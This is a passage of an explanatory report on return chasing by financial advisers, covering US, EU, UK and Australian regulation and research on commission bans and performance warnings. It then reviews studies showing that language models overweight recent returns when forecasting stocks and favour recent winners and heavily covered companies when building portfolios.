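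He has very probably met the suitability rules in both the US and the EU, because a technology fund suits some investors, this client can bear the risk, and a single trade is not excessive. Recommending the same fund to a retired client who needed the money next year would have breached the rules because of her circumstances, not because of his forecast.

Regulation Best Interest and the fiduciary duty require more than suitability rules do. If the fund charges 1.5% a year and a nearly identical one charges 0.2%, the client would pay an extra $130 a year on her $10,000, and the adviser would struggle to explain why that was in her best interest. But that problem comes from the fund's fees. If he had chosen the cheapest technology fund because the sector rose 40%, he would have chased returns just as much, and his recommendation would be much easier to defend.

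Considering alternatives doesn't necessarily prevent return chasing either. An adviser might carefully compare ten funds but rank them by last year's return. He could then document that he considered alternatives, even though he used the wrong criterion to compare them.

Under the UK's Consumer Duty, the FCA does not expect firms to protect customers from investment risks that they understood and accepted, and a fall in technology shares is an obvious risk of a technology fund. US regulators don't judge advice by how it turned out either. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* explains that a broker must comply at the time of the recommendation. The same guidance applies the rule only to firms that have made a recommendation, which matters when a customer's own AI agent chooses the investment.

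So the adviser in this example has probably broken no rules. The only serious argument against him is that he had no reasonable basis for his belief.

### The same switch every quarter

If he does this every quarter, moving the client into whichever fund has just done best, each switch may look as defensible as the first. The US rules therefore also require the trades to be judged as a series. Under FINRA's suitability rule, turnover, the cost-to-equity ratio and in-and-out trading can be evidence that the trading is excessive.

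Turnover here is the year's purchases divided by the account's average value. The cost-to-equity ratio is the year's trading costs divided by the same average, which is the return the account must earn to break even. The SEC and FINRA have often treated turnover above 6, or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20%, as a strong sign of excessive trading, and they have found violations at lower levels. The table applies both measures to the $50,000 account, ignoring price changes and the funds' running costs.

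| Amount switched each quarter | Sales charge on each purchase | Turnover in a year | Cost-to-equity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5% | 0.8 | 4% |
| $50,000 | 5% | 4 | 20% |
| $50,000 | None | 4 | 0% |

If the adviser switches the whole account at a 5% charge, regulators have a good case against him. If he switches only the technology holding, the figures for the whole account look modest. If there are no sales charges, he can chase returns with all of his client's money while the cost measure stays very low. Turnover of 4 could still count against him, but he could reply that trading cost her nothing.

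That gap has widened because many US brokers no longer charge commissions on stocks and exchange-traded funds. The excessive-trading rules developed mainly to deal with churning, where a broker trades to collect commissions. They still apply to return chasing that is frequent and expensive.

The EU's switching test comes closer to addressing the adviser's actual mistake. Suppose a switch costs $500 on a $10,000 holding. If he expects the new fund to beat the old one by 10 percentage points over the next year, he will record a benefit of $1,000 and judge the switch worthwhile. If he expected past winners to do no better than other funds, the benefit would be zero and the switch would fail the test. The result depends entirely on his forecast, but the firm must be able to justify its analysis, so it at least has to record the forecast where a supervisor can question it.

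When clients switch every quarter, a British firm also gets data on its own advice. If its records showed that clients who switched kept falling behind those who stayed put, the firm could not easily call the harm unforeseeable. But it would have to compare the two groups to find this out, because ordinary reports on complaints and fees would not show the gap.

### Can a sincere belief lack a reasonable basis?

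The current rules require an adviser to have a reasonable basis for believing in his recommendation, so sincerity alone does not excuse a mistake. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 23-20* quotes SEC staff as saying that, even after a firm has dealt with its conflicts, it may give advice only if it has such a basis. This requirement applies to both brokers and investment advisers. On paper, then, an adviser with no conflict of interest could breach his duty by recommending a fund solely because it went up.

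In *Hanly v. SEC* (1969), a federal appeals court held that a broker who recommends a security implies that he has an adequate and reasonable basis for doing so. The SEC applied similar reasoning to a whole strategy in *F.J. Kaufman and Company* (1989), where a broker had put customers into a combination of borrowed money, shares and options. The SEC concluded that, because of the costs, a simpler alternative would always have served those customers better. The strategy was therefore unsuitable for all investors, regardless of their wealth or willingness to take risks.

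The Kaufman decision is the best precedent for treating return chasing as a breach, because the broker's fault was misunderstanding the strategy, not recommending it to the wrong customer. But the SEC could prove that flaw with arithmetic, whereas nobody can show in advance that last year's best technology fund will do worse than its rivals, and in many years it won't. An adviser who recommended that fund could even cite the research on momentum. He would be misapplying the research, because he meant to keep the fund for years, but this is harder to prove than a mistake about costs.

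Regulators have mostly used the reasonable-basis requirement against brokers who did not understand or investigate what they were selling. FINRA's findings in *Reg BI and Form CRS* criticize firms that could not show they had researched an issuer, or that relied only on information from the issuer itself. Other examples include recommending leveraged funds without understanding the risk of holding them for longer periods, and high-risk bonds without understanding what happens to bondholders in a default. The SEC's first lawsuit under Regulation Best Interest, in June 2022, accused Western International Securities and five of its brokers of selling $13.3 million of risky, illiquid bonds, partly to retirees, without understanding them well enough.

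FINRA faults firms for relying solely on their past experience with an issuer's earlier offerings, which comes fairly close to faulting them for return chasing. A firm that sells a company's third private bond because the first two paid out is making much the same inference as an adviser who buys a fund for its record. But FINRA objects because the firm didn't investigate the new offering. That objection doesn't cover an adviser who studies a technology fund's holdings, fees and manager and then buys it for its 40% gain, because he did investigate the fund, even though he drew a poor conclusion.

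Asking what a reasonable adviser would believe is also a weak test for return chasing, because ordinary advisers and pension committees favor past winners too. A regulator who called the habit unreasonable would be condemning something close to normal industry practice.

Conflicts of interest are much easier to prove than return chasing. In 2019, 79 investment advisers agreed to return more than $125 million to clients under an SEC program for firms that reported themselves. They had put clients into more expensive versions of funds when cheaper ones were available, without properly disclosing that they were paid for doing so. The SEC could establish this from fee schedules and disclosure documents. No comparable document would show that an adviser put too much weight on last year's return, unless he wrote it down.

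The law can therefore cover sincere but wrong beliefs, although enforcement mostly misses them. Regulators have punished advisers for misunderstanding how a product works, but punishing them for being too optimistic about a mainstream fund would require applying the care obligation more aggressively than in the cases above.

### What stricter duties have changed

Stricter duties improve some advice. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied US sales of variable annuities, which are insurance contracts whose value depends on a set of investment funds. Insurers tended to pay brokers more for selling worse contracts, and sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

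The researchers also studied an earlier Labor Department rule meant to make brokers fiduciaries for retirement accounts. The department completed the rule in 2016, and an appeals court struck it down in 2018. After the rule was proposed, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%. Brokers became more responsive to expenses, and insurers offered relatively more low-expense products. The rule affected the whole country at once, so other changes in the market could explain part of the fall. But sales fell most where the rule threatened brokers' pay, which makes a coincidence less likely.

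*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), by Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, has a better comparison group. Courts in some US states, but not others, impose a fiduciary duty on brokers. The paper compares individual annuity sales in counties on either side of state borders, where customers and local economies should be similar. The duty raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points a year, or $25 on every $10,000.

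A fiduciary duty could produce that result just by raising costs and driving some brokers out of business. Bhattacharya and colleagues used an economic model to separate this effect from a direct improvement in advice, and found that the direct effect was larger. This finding depends more on the model's assumptions than the border comparison does.

Both studies concern annuities, where commissions are high and a bad product is fairly easy to identify from its terms. Neither measures how the recommended investments ranked on past returns. An adviser under a fiduciary duty could choose cheaper annuities and still fill them with last year's best funds. The results are good evidence that duties can weaken the effect of conflicts of interest, but they don't show whether duties correct advisers' mistaken beliefs.

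### Banning commissions

The UK went further at the end of 2012, when its Retail Distribution Review stopped advisers from taking commissions from product providers on new investment advice and had clients pay them directly instead. A review for the FCA by the consultancy Europe Economics (2014) found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, while products that had paid little or no commission, such as index funds, gained, as one would expect if commissions had been distorting advice.

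The ban may also have left more people without an adviser. According to official estimates, about 40% of retail investment products were sold without advice in 2011–12, rising to about two-thirds a couple of years later. In 2016 the Financial Advice Market Review, by the Treasury and the FCA, reported that 32% of advice firms wanted clients to have more than £100,000, up from 13% in 2013. The growth of online platforms probably explains some of the shift to sales without advice, and some customers who lost their advisers may be better off. But savers who choose their own funds can chase returns too, so a ban could reduce return chasing among advisers and still have little effect on the overall amount.

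Australia combined a ban on commissions with a best-interest duty in 2013, although it let many existing commissions continue for years. In 2018, its regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, reported that other companies' products made up 79% of the approved product lists at the country's five largest financial institutions, yet 68% of clients' money went into the institutions' own products. The regulator also reviewed a sample of client files and found that advisers had failed to demonstrate compliance with the best-interest duty in 75% of them. It thought 10% of the advice was likely to leave the client significantly worse off.

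The 75% figure includes cases of poor record-keeping, and the review focused on advice to move into in-house products, where problems were likely. Still, several years after the new duty took effect, employers' interests continued to influence what advisers recommended.

These evaluations don't report whether advisers bought fewer of last year's winners once commissions stopped. A researcher with trading records from before and after the British ban at the end of 2012 could test this by scoring advisers' purchases as the Canadian study did, then comparing the change in scores with the change among savers who had no adviser. A large fall in return chasing among advised clients alone would suggest that commissions had caused much of it.

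### Do warnings about past performance work?

Regulators target return chasing directly with only one measure, the warning on advertisements and fund documents. American fund advertisements that show returns must state that past performance does not guarantee future results. The EU requires a prominent warning that past performance is not a reliable indicator of future results, and forbids firms from making past returns the most prominent feature of their marketing.

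In *Worthless Warnings?*, Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010) tested the standard American warning by showing people advertisements for a fund with high past returns, with or without the warning. Those who saw it were just as willing to invest as those who did not, and expected equally high returns. A stronger warning that high returns generally do not persist reduced both willingness to invest and expected returns.

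The standard sentence, that past returns do not guarantee future returns, would be true even if past returns were an excellent guide to the future. A reader can accept it and still believe that last year's winner will probably win again. The stronger warning directly contradicts that belief. However, the experiment measured intentions after a single advertisement, and people may pay less attention to any wording they have seen hundreds of times.

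People find it difficult to ignore past returns even when they have good reason to. In *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?* (2010), Choi, Laibson and Madrian asked university staff and students, including MBA students, to divide $10,000 among four funds that all tracked the same index of US shares, and rewarded them according to how their portfolios later performed. The funds held almost the same shares, so the sensible choice was the one with the lowest fees. Most participants failed to minimize fees, even when the researchers gave them a summary of the fees. They gave a lot of weight to each fund's return since its launch, but these returns differed mainly because the funds had started in different years.

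Disclosure can also encourage return chasing. In 2012 the Labor Department began requiring 401(k) plans to give savers a comparison of their funds' fees and past returns. Kronlund, Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu (2021), in *Out of Sight No More?*, found that after the change savers responded more to fees, as the department had hoped, but also to short-term performance, which the comparison included.

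Israel's regulator prohibited retirement funds from displaying returns for periods shorter than twelve months, although savers could still find or work out the monthly figures. *The Display of Information and Household Investment Behavior* (Shaton, 2017) compared the affected funds with others that the change did not cover. Savers' money followed the past month's returns less closely, they traded less, and they moved toward riskier funds, perhaps because they saw fewer short-term losses. This is stronger evidence than the warning experiments, because the savers were investing real money. The rule also achieved more than the standard warning did, without changing anyone's legal duties or trying to persuade savers. But a fund could still advertise that it had gained 40% in the past twelve months.

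## Do language models expect recent returns to continue?

Many of the language models that researchers have tested most closely, which date from 2024 and 2025, predict that recent returns will continue. When they forecast a stock's return from its past returns, they give the most weight to the latest one. The Canadian advisers seem to have held a similar belief. Some newer models have made sensible forecasts in experiments where they could calculate an asset's value, which is rarely possible with a real stock. There is much less evidence about the models that customers were connecting to their brokerage accounts in late 2026.

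### Weights on past returns

To measure extrapolation, researchers collect thousands of forecasts and estimate how strongly each past return influences them:

forecast = constant + w₁ × latest month's return + w₂ × previous month's return + … + unexplained remainder

They then estimate the same equation with the stock's actual next return in place of the forecast. Momentum could justify a positive weight in the forecasts. But the forecaster extrapolates too much if the weights estimated from its forecasts are higher than those estimated from actual returns.

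Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, applied this method to Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba. They gave it the past twelve monthly returns of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, and asked for the next month's return. The test covered 2016 to 2024. They left out names and dates so that the model could not recall what had happened.

| Past return | Weight in the model's forecasts | Weight in actual returns |
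|---|---|---|
| Latest month | 0.394 | −0.048 |
| One month earlier | 0.111 | −0.020 |
| Two months earlier | 0.035 | −0.026 |
| Eleven months earlier | 0.025 | −0.019 |

If one stock gained 10% last month and a similar one stayed flat, the model would forecast that the first will return about 3.9 percentage points more next month. In the actual data, the first stock would return about 0.5 points less on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Past returns explained less than 1% of the variation in actual returns, so a good forecaster would have given the two stocks nearly the same forecast.

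Momentum strategies do little to justify these forecasts. Momentum investors often leave out the latest month's return to avoid short-term reversals, but Qwen3-32B gave that month by far the most weight.

### GPT-4o's stock rankings

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) compared stock rankings by OpenAI's GPT-4o with those by users of Forcerank, a website that ran contests in which people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do over the following week. For each of 1,283 contests, the researchers gave GPT-4o the ten stocks' returns over the previous twelve weeks, again without naming the stocks, and asked for its own ranking.

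When ranking stocks, GPT-4o gave the latest week's return more than ten times as much weight as the previous week's. For the human contestants, the ratio was about three. Both expected recent returns to continue, but actual returns tended to reverse. When Chen and colleagues replaced past returns with each stock's past rank among the ten, they could explain 84% of the variation in GPT-4o's rankings. Most of that came from the latest week, so the model was largely ordering the stocks by last week's performance.

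The stocks GPT-4o ranked higher went on to do worse, most clearly for the part of the ranking that past returns explain. GPT-4o also responded more strongly to recent gains than to recent losses, while people did the opposite. Return chasing comes from extrapolating gains rather than losses.

The contest format may exaggerate the bias, because a forecaster who considers past returns almost useless for prediction still has to rank ten stocks, and last week's order is an obvious choice. But GPT-4o reported an average confidence of 73% in its rankings, which is far too high for a guess. The Qwen3-32B test avoids this problem because it asked the model to predict a return, and the model could have predicted the same return for every stock.

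Chen and colleagues checked several other explanations. GPT-4o extrapolated about as much in simulated contests from 2024, after its training data ended, which suggests that it wasn't simply recalling the period from that data. The model still relied heavily on the latest week when the researchers added market data and company accounts to the prompt, and it extrapolated from price charts as well as from numbers.

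The researchers also gave GPT-4o twelve months of S&P 500 returns and asked whether the market would rise, fall or stay flat over the next six months, repeating this for 438 different months. The latest month again had the most weight in its forecasts, although none of the past months' returns helped to predict what the market did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and OpenAI's o1-preview gave similar forecasts with similar weights.

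The researchers then replaced the real returns with simulated ones. In some series, good months tended to follow good months, and in others they tended to follow bad ones. The weight GPT-4o put on the latest month hardly changed, falling from 6.6 in the most persistent series to 5.9 in the series that reversed most strongly, where the correct weight would be slightly negative. GPT-4o therefore expected the latest return to continue whether or not returns in the series tended to persist.

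Chen and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4o estimates the uncertainty of its forecasts. They gave it up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked for a range that should contain the next month's return 80% of the time. Its ranges contained the return about 69% of the time, whereas ranges taken directly from each stock's own history would have done so 78% of the time. Company finance chiefs in an earlier survey did much worse, with 80% ranges for the market that contained the result only 36% of the time. Still, an agent that underestimates uncertainty may put too much money into one stock, whatever its reason for choosing it.

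### Series with a known answer

Real returns are so noisy that nobody can say what the correct forecast for a particular month would have been. Researchers can get around this by generating a series themselves, with an average of zero:

next value = ρ × latest value + random shock

Here ρ (rho) is the persistence of the series. When ρ is 0, the latest value doesn't help predict the next one, and when ρ is 1, every shock has a permanent effect. If ρ is 0.4 and the latest value is 30, the correct forecast is 12 for the next value and 4.8 for the one after. A forecaster who regularly predicts 20 instead of 12 is extrapolating too much.

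Afrouzi and colleagues (2023) used such series to test people in *Overreaction in Expectations*, and Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B. The forecaster predicts each value twice, first from two periods before and then from one. The revision is the second forecast minus the first, and the error is the actual value minus the second forecast. The researchers then estimate how the two are related:

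error = a + b × revision + unexplained remainder

If the forecaster uses new information correctly, *b* is zero, because nothing known at the time of the forecast predicts the error. A negative *b* means values tend to fall short of the forecast after the forecaster raises it, which is a sign of overreaction. For example, the correct forecast for a series with no persistence is always zero, so someone who raises it to 10 after seeing a high value will be 10 too high on average.

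Qwen3-32B overreacted at all six levels of persistence in the experiment. The estimate of *b* was −0.456 when persistence was 0 and shrank steadily to −0.260 when it was 1. So when the model raised its forecast by 10 in the series without persistence, the actual value fell short of the forecast by 4.6 on average. People in the original experiment also overreacted most when persistence was lowest.

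These results are weaker evidence of extrapolation than the stock forecasts, because random noise in the model's answers would also make *b* negative. A forecast that is too high by accident counts as an upward revision and then produces a negative error. Noise is less of a concern in the stock test, where it would make the weights on past returns less precise but not larger on average. The prompt may also have contributed to the negative *b*, because it asked for the change from the latest value, which encourages forecasts close to that value. A forecaster who always predicted no change would get a *b* of −0.5 at zero persistence, close to the model's result. But the same forecaster would get 0 at a persistence of 1, where Qwen3-32B got −0.260, so staying close to the latest value cannot be the whole explanation.

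### Models that extrapolate less

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and newer models had more rational beliefs. They tested twelve models from four companies on questions psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions about beliefs, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro did so on only two.

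They also showed some of the models charts of artificial series like those above and calculated the persistence that the forecasts implied. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made one-step-ahead forecasts that implied close to the true persistence. Smaller models from the same companies overestimated it. The researchers count GPT-4o among the smaller models, so Chen and colleagues may have done most of their tests on a model especially prone to extrapolating.

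However, the larger models also overestimated persistence when they forecast five steps ahead, especially when true persistence was low. If true persistence (ρ) is 0.6 and the current value is 30 above average, the correct forecast for five steps later is only about 2 above average (30 × 0.6⁵). A forecast of 10 above average would imply a persistence of 0.8. The five-step error is worrying because investors usually hold a fund for much longer than one period.

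The two studies may disagree partly because their forecast horizons differ. Chen and colleagues asked for six-month forecasts of the market. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated in that study despite being newer than the large models that Bini and colleagues tested, so newer models are not reliably free of the bias.

Experiments with simulated markets also give mixed results. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) reports that agents using the older GPT-3.5 reasoned as trend followers. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), however, most models forecast prices more accurately than human traders did, and prices usually stayed near the value justified by the asset's future income (its fundamental value).

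The widest comparison comes from Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, who tested 15 models. Six agents repeatedly forecast the price of an asset that pays an average dividend of 3 per period, while cash earns 5%. Its fundamental value is 60 (3 ÷ 0.05). The market price depends on the agents' forecasts:

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) ÷ 1.05

If all six agents forecast a price of 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 200, it is about 193, so a shared belief in rising prices is largely self-fulfilling. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

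In markets where all six agents used the same model, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash forecast at or very near 60 throughout. OpenAI's o3-mini and Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in every run, and in nearly all of these bubbles prices rose too fast for rational expectations to explain. OpenAI's o3 also produced a bubble in every run, but prices rose that fast in few of its bubbles. Qwen3-32B, the model in the stock-return study, produced a bubble in 40% of runs.

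When the other five agents used Qwen3-14B, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash did not keep to the fundamental value. Their forecasts began near 60, but they switched to following the trend after those forecasts missed. The experiment rewarded accuracy, and in a market full of trend followers the trend continues for a while, so expecting it to continue was not a mistake. Still, a model that forecasts well in a calm market may not ignore a rally.

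The two models' success is also less reassuring because both could identify the published experiment from its instructions. Saxena and colleagues doubt that this explains their main results, since no model reproduced the human results exactly. A bigger limitation is that the instructions included both numbers the agents needed to calculate the fundamental value. The models in the stock-return tests had only past returns, and even a professional analyst with full company accounts can only estimate a stock's value.

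### Current models with tools

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were several generations old by late 2026. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3, all released between June and August 2026. The models could look up prices, technical indicators, rankings and news before forecasting a stock's return over periods from one day to about six months. This task is much closer to what a trading agent does than ranking ten unnamed rows of numbers.

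The three models predicted a gain in 69% to 70% of the 396 tasks, but the stock rose in only 51%. The typical forecast was about 0.4 times as large as the actual move. Neither result is clearly a mistake, although Guo and colleagues treat both as weaknesses. Stocks rise somewhat more often than they fall, so a forecaster with no other information should always predict a gain. And because most of a stock's movement is unpredictable, a sensible forecast will usually be much smaller than the actual move.

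A model could be too optimistic about every stock without favoring recent winners, so neither result measures extrapolation. Guo and colleagues did not estimate the weights on past returns, but they compared the models with a simple momentum rule. The rule predicted the direction correctly in 60% of tasks, and the models did so in 78% to 82%. The models' predictions must have differed from the rule's fairly often, which suggests that the models were doing more than extending recent trends.

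Those success rates are too high because the researchers selected tasks in which the evidence available beforehand pointed toward what later happened. On all 412 candidate tasks from March to June 2026, the momentum rule scored higher than each of the three models on a measure that combines direction and size.

An agent that can run code might avoid extrapolation by estimating the weights itself. It would need years of data on many stocks, since twelve monthly returns for one company are far too few. It would also have to choose the right calculation, because it could just as easily write an error-free program that ranks stocks by last year's return and buys the top ten. More generally, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (August 2026), a survey, concludes that evidence that language models improve forecasts from numerical data "remains limited". The models' main uses in forecasting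 are handling text, managing the workflow and explaining results.

### Where the bias might come from

One proposed cause is the text that models learn from. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of writing, which includes financial journalism, analysts' reports and investment forums. People often write there as if recent performance will continue. Chen and colleagues argue that models learn this tendency from the text, as do Gao and colleagues.

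Gao and colleagues suggest that a later stage of training may reinforce the expectation that recent returns will continue. In this stage, developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then train it to produce answers that people prefer. If the raters share that expectation, they may prefer forecasts that match it.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them separately. Gao and colleagues largely corrected the bias with further training, so it is not a fixed feature of the model's design. That result does not show how the model acquired the bias, however. Comparing the same model before and after the rating stage would help separate the two causes.

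One of Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that beliefs about the stock market don't fully explain why GPT-4o overweights recent returns. When they described the same numbers as changes in companies' cash flows, its forecasts weighted the past figures very similarly. They conclude that the model overweights recent figures in financial data generally. Qwen3-32B's overreaction to artificial series also fits this view. GPT-4o could still have learned the tendency from text, since people also extend recent trends when they write about many subjects other than the stock market.

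The bias doesn't seem to come from ignorance. When asked which mistakes investors make with past returns, GPT-4o names extrapolation, and it can summarize the research on short-term reversals. Yet when Chen and colleagues asked it to explain its market forecasts, it mainly cited positive recent returns.

Saxena and colleagues tested one cause directly, although they studied bubbles, not stock forecasts. Qwen3-14B can work through a problem in writing before it answers, and users can switch this reasoning off. Under otherwise identical conditions, the model produced bubbles with reasoning on but not with it off. The researchers think bubbles require models that can project an accelerating trend but cannot work out the fundamental value. If they are right, giving a weaker model more time to reason could make its extrapolation worse.

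## Do portfolios built by AI favour recent winners?

The answer depends a good deal on what the client asks for. When people ask language models for stocks that will beat the market, the models mostly recommend large, well-known companies whose shares have already risen. When people ask how to divide their savings between stocks and safer investments, recent models mostly recommend diversified funds. A biased forecast harms a client only if it affects what she buys, so these recommendations, and the trades that agents make in simulated and real markets, matter more to her than forecasting errors.

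### Stocks chosen to beat the market

Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected stock recommendations from several models every day from August 2025. They recorded each recommendation before anyone knew how the stock would do, so the models could not have learned the outcome in training. According to Altiorem's summary, *AI managed household portfolios*, the researchers tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In some prompts they asked for a portfolio that would beat a market index over one year, and in others they asked the model to actively manage an existing portfolio.

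ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about 20 stocks and put 18% to 20% of the money in the chipmaker Nvidia. Gemini's portfolios were more concentrated, with a median of 4.5 stocks. Chip companies made up an average of 40.9% of holdings across all the portfolios. The models favored large companies, expensive growth stocks and stocks with momentum. The portfolios became more concentrated as the models continued to manage them, according to ThinkAdvisor, a trade publication for advisers.

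Over six months, the recommended stocks beat the S&P 500 by 1.748 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. To see whether this reflected skill, Carlin and colleagues compared each stock with a group of companies that had a similar size, price relative to book value, and return over the previous year. If Nvidia gained 12% while other large, expensive recent winners gained 11%, only the one-point difference would count as an abnormal return. After this adjustment, the advantage fell to 0.644 points, which could be due to chance.

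The adjustment compares recent winners with other recent winners, which removes any profit or loss from holding winners in general. The models seem to have had no special skill in choosing among these stocks, but favoring them did not hurt returns over those six months. About 1.1 points of the advantage came from the kinds of stocks the models preferred, which happened to be doing well.

The actively managed portfolios also changed quickly. Daily turnover ranged from 3.13% for ChatGPT 5.0 to 9.05% for Claude. Over a year, that is roughly 8 to 23 times the portfolio's value, above the 6 times that often worries US regulators. The request for active management may have encouraged some of this trading, but momentum does little to justify it because these models were replacing holdings within weeks.

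### Recent winners or recent headlines?

Carlin and colleagues concluded that the models' stock recommendations depend more on media attention than on anything else. The average company in the portfolios had received about 156,800 news articles, compared with 16,500 for the average company in a standard database of US firms. CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026), an opinion article, offers a possible explanation. Models learn from text, and people write far more about some companies than others, so a small industrial firm with improving profits may get a cautious assessment because little has been written about it.

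A model that recommends Nvidia because the company is famous isn't strictly chasing returns, since it might also recommend the stock after a bad year if people kept writing about it. We can't tell from the recommendations collected so far whether models are responding to fame or to recent returns, because many of the most discussed companies of 2025 were also among the biggest winners. A long fall in AI stocks would help distinguish the two. Models that kept recommending the same famous companies would probably be responding to fame, while models that switched to whatever had risen would be chasing returns.

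The distinction between buying stocks in the news and buying recent winners matters less to the customer, because journalists tend to write about companies whose shares have soared. An agent that buys what is in the news will therefore buy many stocks that have just gone up, usually without a plan for selling them.

In a simulation, researchers can separate the effect of news from that of past returns. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six small and mid-size models trade 56 large US stocks, making one decision every five trading days. Each prompt listed every stock's recent returns, its distance from its highest price of the past year, and a news score based on the tone of its headlines. Wang then estimated how each feature changed the chance that a model would buy the stock.

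Only the news score made a purchase more likely in all five models that traded regularly. A rise of one standard deviation in the score added between 0.3 and 4.4 percentage points to the chance of a purchase, which averaged 3%. Yet the score was almost unrelated to how the stock did over the following week. When Wang removed the headlines or swapped them between companies, two of the models earned about as much as before.

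Models that get no news rely on past returns instead. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had ten models trade large Chinese stocks using only price and volume data, with company names and dates hidden. One of them, Step-3.5-Flash, explained a purchase by the stock's 20-day return ranking first, and a sale partly by the stock being "not in the top-15 by 20-day return". When it could see the real names, it also cited companies' reputations, calling one a "liquor leader".

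The reason a model gives for a trade may not be the real one. But the ten models' portfolios leaned toward volatile stocks that had recently moved, and news can't have been the cause. The two trials suggest that models buy stocks that look successful in the information they receive, whether because of good headlines or high recent returns.

### Popular stocks in a $10,000 portfolio

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, studied a request closer to what a new investor might type. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and an early version of Google's Gemini how to invest $10,000. The imaginary investor was 15, 30 or 50 years old and willing to take few, some or a lot of risks. The researchers ran each of the 27 combinations of model, age and risk level ten times, for 270 prompts in all.

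They compared the recommended portfolios with a fund that tracks the world's stock markets, and found higher risks on all five of their measures:

- Geography. The models put over 93% of stock investments in US companies, compared with 59% in the world fund.
- Sectors. The portfolios were more concentrated, especially in technology and consumer companies.
- Trend chasing. Up to 27.92% of the money went into three heavily traded stocks, compared with 9% in the world fund.
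- Active investment. Over 51% went into actively managed funds or single stocks.
- Costs. The recommended funds charged more.

To measure trend chasing, Winder and colleagues broke each fund down into the stocks it held. They added up the share of the portfolio in the three stocks that investors had traded most often over the previous three months. This measures popularity rather than trend chasing, since investors also trade a stock heavily when its price is collapsing.

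Some of the excess probably comes from the preference for American companies. If all three stocks were American, a portfolio with 93% in the US would hold about 14% in them (9% × 93 ÷ 59) without favoring them over other US stocks. That still leaves a gap of up to 14 points.

The share in the three popular stocks also varied with the investor's stated attitude to risk, from as little as 0.67% for cautious investors to as much as 38.18% for those willing to take a lot of risks. The models offered cautious investors more bonds, which explains part of the difference. But an investor who wants more risk could hold more of a diversified stock fund, and these models also gave her popular stocks.

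Because ChatGPT 3.5 was already outdated when the study appeared, Winder and colleagues ran another 90 prompts on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The resulting portfolios also exceeded the benchmark for trend chasing and were even more concentrated by sector. Those models are now old too. The researchers also found that some added instructions reduced the problem.

### Ordinary questions and newer models

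In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave much more sensible advice. They asked roughly 1,000 US adults to write prompts describing their finances and asking for advice on spending and investing. The researchers then simulated 1,000 lifetimes, from age 22 to 89, in which people followed the model's advice.

For each simulated year, they picked a prompt written by someone of similar age, income and employment, replaced its figures with the simulated person's, and sent it to the model. A second model converted the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest in four kinds of asset: safe assets, diversified stock funds, individual stocks, and other risky assets such as gold and crypto. The simulation then drew random investment returns, pay changes and job losses.

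Most survey respondents would have been better off following the advice than continuing as they were. A third owned no stocks, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, over 99% of people invested in stocks and almost everyone over 30 had substantial savings. The share of wealth in stocks averaged about 65% and declined after age 45. People who held individual stocks had only 2% to 3% of their wealth in them.

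The advice left some groups with less money than others. Prompts by people with low financial literacy led to $45,878 less wealth at age 60 than prompts by more financially literate people, mainly because the model recommended fewer stocks. Prompts by people who had not used AI for financial advice before led to $99,797 less than prompts by those who had, mainly through lower saving. Women's prompts led to $59,890 less than men's.

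*What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that women more often mentioned groceries and loans in their prompts, while men more often mentioned portfolios and crypto. But wording explained only about two-thirds of the gender difference in recommended stocks. The rest remained when the researchers attached random gender labels to the same prompts. Holding fewer stocks lowers both expected wealth and risk, so it is not always worse advice, but nobody has a good reason to want a different portfolio because of a random label.

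These portfolios are very different from the ones with a fifth of their money in Nvidia. Much of the difference probably comes from what the models were asked. Carlin and colleagues asked for stocks that would beat an index, while the survey respondents asked how to invest their savings. The simulation also gave the models little opportunity to chase returns, because it showed them a person's current balances but no market history. The researchers also did not record how well the recommended funds had done the year before.

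The advice did tend to keep recent winners. If rising prices increased a person's share in stocks by 5 percentage points, the advice typically left it about 5 points higher, whereas the researchers' model of sensible behavior would have brought it back down. An earlier study found that real households reversed about half of such changes. Keeping a winner is not return chasing, which means buying what has recently risen, but it does let the customer's risk grow after a good year. A robo-adviser would prevent this by rebalancing.

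### Skill or a rising market?

Several trading trials have reported that AI agents beat an index, which might seem to justify their taste for recent winners. But anyone who holds stocks in a rising market makes money. Zhu and colleagues therefore split each model's return into three parts:

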